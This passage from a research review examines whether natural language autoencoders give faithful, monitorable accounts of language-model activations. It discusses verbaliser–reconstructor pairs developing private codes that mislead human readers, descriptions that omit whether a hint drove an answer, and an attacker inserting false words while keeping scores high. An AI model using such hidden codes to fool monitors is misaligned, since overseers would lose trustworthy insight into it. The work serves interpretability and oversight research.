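| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders got almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. They had the same target and objective, so the difference in true claims came from the guesses they started with. Training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate, which agrees with the rise in confabulation that Lek and colleagues measured. The judge seems to have been strict, because the verbaliser that started with false guesses earned very little credit overall, even though it correctly reported in a published example that the passage broke off at "exer". The model was also small, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues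 found far more accurate descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false descriptions can score so well. The first is that a few true details are enough. Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when it invented everything else. Earlier work had found that the score depends mostly on a description's last paragraph, which concerns that word. Zhang and Turner therefore trained another autoencoder using only the last paragraph of each ordinary guess. It reached 0.67 after 540 rounds, while the full version reached 0.70 after about 780.

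The other possible explanation is that the false claims themselves carry information. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about craft workshops and another about library catalogues, the reconstructor can learn which claims go with which subjects. The last-paragraph experiment supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. A more direct test would be to delete the last paragraph from the false descriptions and see how much of the 0.68 remained.

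### Swapping "cat" and "dog"

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else. The table shows this for an activation from a story about a cat.

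| Pair of models | Description | What the reconstructor works from | Score | What a person concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "A cat is stuck in a tree" | "A cat is stuck in a tree" | 0.7 | The story is about a cat |
| Swapped | "A dog is stuck in a tree" | "A cat is stuck in a tree" | 0.7 | The story is about a dog |

If σ is the swap and *z* is the original description, the reconstructor's output is

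AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

Swapping the words in the descriptions does not change the reconstruction of any activation, or any score calculated from it, if the swap is undone before reconstruction. This is true even if the swap replaces each description with an unrelated text. A person who knew the swap could read the new descriptions as well as the old ones. How useful a description is to a reader therefore depends on whether the reader and the verbaliser give words the same meanings, which the score does not measure.

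The proof does not show that trained autoencoders use such codes, and the warm start and the style penalty both discourage them. If "dog" secretly meant cat, a French translation would say "chien", which would mislead the reconstructor and lower the score unless the code also covered French. Translation barely lowered Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' scores, so such codes are unlikely to explain much of their results.

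Codes did appear in a simpler setting. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes small autoencoders trained on stories and market scenes generated from templates, so every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, the share of claims in the coded positions that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected its reconstructions, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

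### The right conversation, the wrong details

Denamganaï then tested what readers could learn from the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote short, true accounts of four aspects, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It also wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one true account mentioned a "reality-shifting" adventure, and an altered version mentioned a "time-traveling" one. The reader had to rank the true account above the altered versions, using a description of a single activation from near the end of the conversation.

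The basic score is the share of rival accounts ranked below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. Readers can spot a rival by its awkward wording, which is a form of leakage, so Denamganaï also scored each reader with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gain is the improvement over that wrong-evidence score, divided by the largest improvement possible. Mayne and colleagues use the same formula with a different baseline.

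A language model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 with the right ones and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The gain of 0.052 is 12% of the possible 0.437. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, and the reader only had to identify the right conversation. The table shows the gains for Qwen.

| Reader and evidence | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting close rivals | Rejecting close rivals after the true account is reworded |
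|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 63.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Simple probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The reconstructors, used as readers, turn the description and each account into activations and compare them. The probe is a formula that predicts a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation. When the true account was reworded, the reconstructors and the probe lost most of their gain against close rivals, so they had mainly been matching its wording. The language model kept its small gain, which was about 25% on Gemma's descriptions with either wording.

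A description can therefore pick out a conversation and still be little help in deciding whether the user wanted to shift reality or travel in time. The comparison with the transcript slightly exaggerates the gap, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge reading the transcript could reject. The description also can't contain more information about the conversation than the transcript does, since the target computes the activation from the transcript.

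Private codes between verbalisers and reconstructors don't explain the failure. Gemma's reconstructor was never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, yet it rejected rival accounts about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. The reverse comparison showed some effect, with Gemma's reconstructor gaining 12.2 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did. Rewording the true accounts removed this advantage, and neither autoencoder came close to matching the transcript.

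Denamganaï also compared the autoencoders with two other ways of turning activations into text. The *logit lens*, which requires no training, applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the most likely tokens. An *Activation Oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A language model given the oracle's answers rejected rivals with a gain of 19%, compared with at most 7% for one given the logit lens's lists. The oracle might do better with specific questions. This test used only the prompt "Describe this text", applied the oracle to a layer it had not been trained on, and did not include the accounts it was supposed to help distinguish in its input.

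The missing details may not have been in the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that a probe on Qwen's activations recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the general subject. If a detail is absent, a generator can report it correctly only by guessing, and a better verbaliser should leave it out. A fairer test would therefore use information that a probe can recover.

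### Whether a hint caused the answer

In Denamganaï's second experiment, the target model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and some prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly hidden grading function. For example, Qwen might answer B without a hint and D when a professor favours D, in which case the hint caused the answer. In a control prompt, the professor favours B and Qwen still answers B. The answer agrees with the hint in both transcripts, so a transcript alone doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer.

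Readers chose between an account that attributed the model's answer to the hint and one that attributed it to the model's own knowledge. A reader who knew the correct answers could pick the right account without using the description, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers only on questions with wrong hints. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% for either model, with or without this restriction. Of the descriptions of activations just before the answer, none of the 465 for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

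However, a simple probe could detect from the same activations whether the hint had caused the answer, with an AUC of 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two sets of questions and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The activations therefore contained the information, and the verbaliser must have lost it. The probe did have the advantage of training on labelled examples, and Denamganaï read the activations at the position where a probe worked best on Qwen. Descriptions of activations from the end of the hint did mention its content, but they did so whether or not the hint later changed the answer.

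In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a related test on Qwen3-8B. Thirty questions had their correct answers marked with a black square, and the last had a wrong answer marked. A judge read a description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other descriptions labelled by whether the mark had influenced the model. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that explanation, though it comes from different models and a different task.

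### What further training improves

On other tasks, more training eventually made the descriptions less useful, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 rounds each. In one test, Qwen answered mathematics problems immediately, and a judge looked for a plausible method in the description, such as "using Vieta's formula". In another, the judge had to work out from the descriptions when a piece of prose had been written. Performance on both tests improved for about 100 rounds and then declined. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training replaced details useful to an investigator with details more useful to the reconstructor.

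The conflict doesn't affect every use. A third test used target models trained to keep a word secret, and the descriptions continued to reveal more of these words for most of the training. The best time to stop training therefore depends on what the user wants to find out.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbaliser for claims that a judge could confirm and penalised it for false ones. When they did this throughout training, its descriptions became vague. One passage came from an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy mentioned a "likely university setting". The second description is better supported by the source but omits the kind of detail an investigator might want.

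Using the extra reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better. It made the claims substantially more accurate, and a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The only clear loss was that the descriptions less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the activations. Much of the conflict between accuracy and detail in the first attempt therefore came from how the researchers trained the generator.

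### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to calling these descriptions explanations. They imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second claims to explain what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

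They contrast this with an experiment on how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had proposed that the model first represents Texas and then uses that representation to produce "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A reconstruction score does not test what an activation does.

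Anthropic announced the method under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who takes that title literally will treat a description as the model's testimony, or the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

Some descriptions have also passed tests other than reconstruction, which is the best reply to this concern. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a planned rhyme in a description or changed "rewarded" to "penalised", the target model's behaviour often changed to match. Investigators who used the descriptions also identified a model's implanted motive more often than those who used other tools. Both results would be hard to explain if the descriptions had nothing to do with what the model was doing.

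Other studies show that the descriptions can reveal things a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a piece of prose. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions helped Qwen report what it had inferred but did not reveal anything a more capable reader couldn't infer from the text.

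A secret word is different, because it may never appear in the conversation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a model trained to conceal a word, then turned the difference into text. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can change behaviour, but think this shows only that the edited word picks out a state with some influence on the output. The state behind "rewarded" might be a belief about the task, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to choose even numbers. The edit could affect any of these in the same way.

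Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score proves, but their division between identifying and explaining is less clear in practice. If a description mentions a plan to end a line with "rabbit", the same words identify the activation and predict what the model will write. The editing experiments test that prediction. They recommend such edits as an easy way to check claims about what a state does, and would label untested claims as hypotheses. Claims about hidden goals and strategic deception are the hardest to check, because researchers have no independent record of the model's goals. In the successful investigations, researchers had planted the motive and could therefore verify it.

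### Changing the target so that claims can be checked

Where no record exists, developers can try to create one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training the target to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. The method, RECAP, adds small prediction formulas to one of the target's layers while the target is still learning. In the main test, these formulas predict which words from a chosen list have appeared in the recent text. The target minimises

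language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction loss on the chosen facts

where *w* sets the importance of the second goal. The researcher then discards the formulas and trains new probes to check that the facts really are readable.

On the artificial stories and market scenes, new probes could read all the chosen facts. Autoencoders trained on the new targets described those facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The target's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 0.1% on average.

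The paper also tested the method on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The AUC in the table measures how well a new probe distinguishes passages containing a word from passages without it.

| Chosen words | Rise in loss (nats) | Fall in probability of the correct token | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | About 1% | 0.97–0.99 |
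| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 13–18% | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 words, the harm to the model was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512, it was substantial, perhaps because the layer has only 768 numbers to hold everything the model needs. The facts also become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers keep maintaining them.

The autoencoder's text improved less than the probe. About 44% of the words it named had occurred in the passage, compared with 6% for the ordinary target. More than half its claims were still false, even though the activation contained the information needed to correct them. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. For the chosen words, a user would do better to trust the probe and treat the text as a list of claims to check.

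The probe also resisted a simulated attacker who replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The best edits avoided about 87% of the fall in score that a false word would normally cause. The probe still distinguished the false words from the true ones with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary target performed at chance.

These benefits apply only to facts that someone chose in advance. For words outside the list, the probe worked no better than on the ordinary target, so the method could miss a danger that nobody had anticipated. A bank could use the method to keep an applicant's income readable in its next loan model, but not to find out why the old one refused her. Even in the new model, the probe would show only that the activation contained her income. When the paper's experiments altered the monitored activations of Pythia-160M,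 the model's behaviour barely changed, so a fact can be easy to read and have almost no effect on the output.
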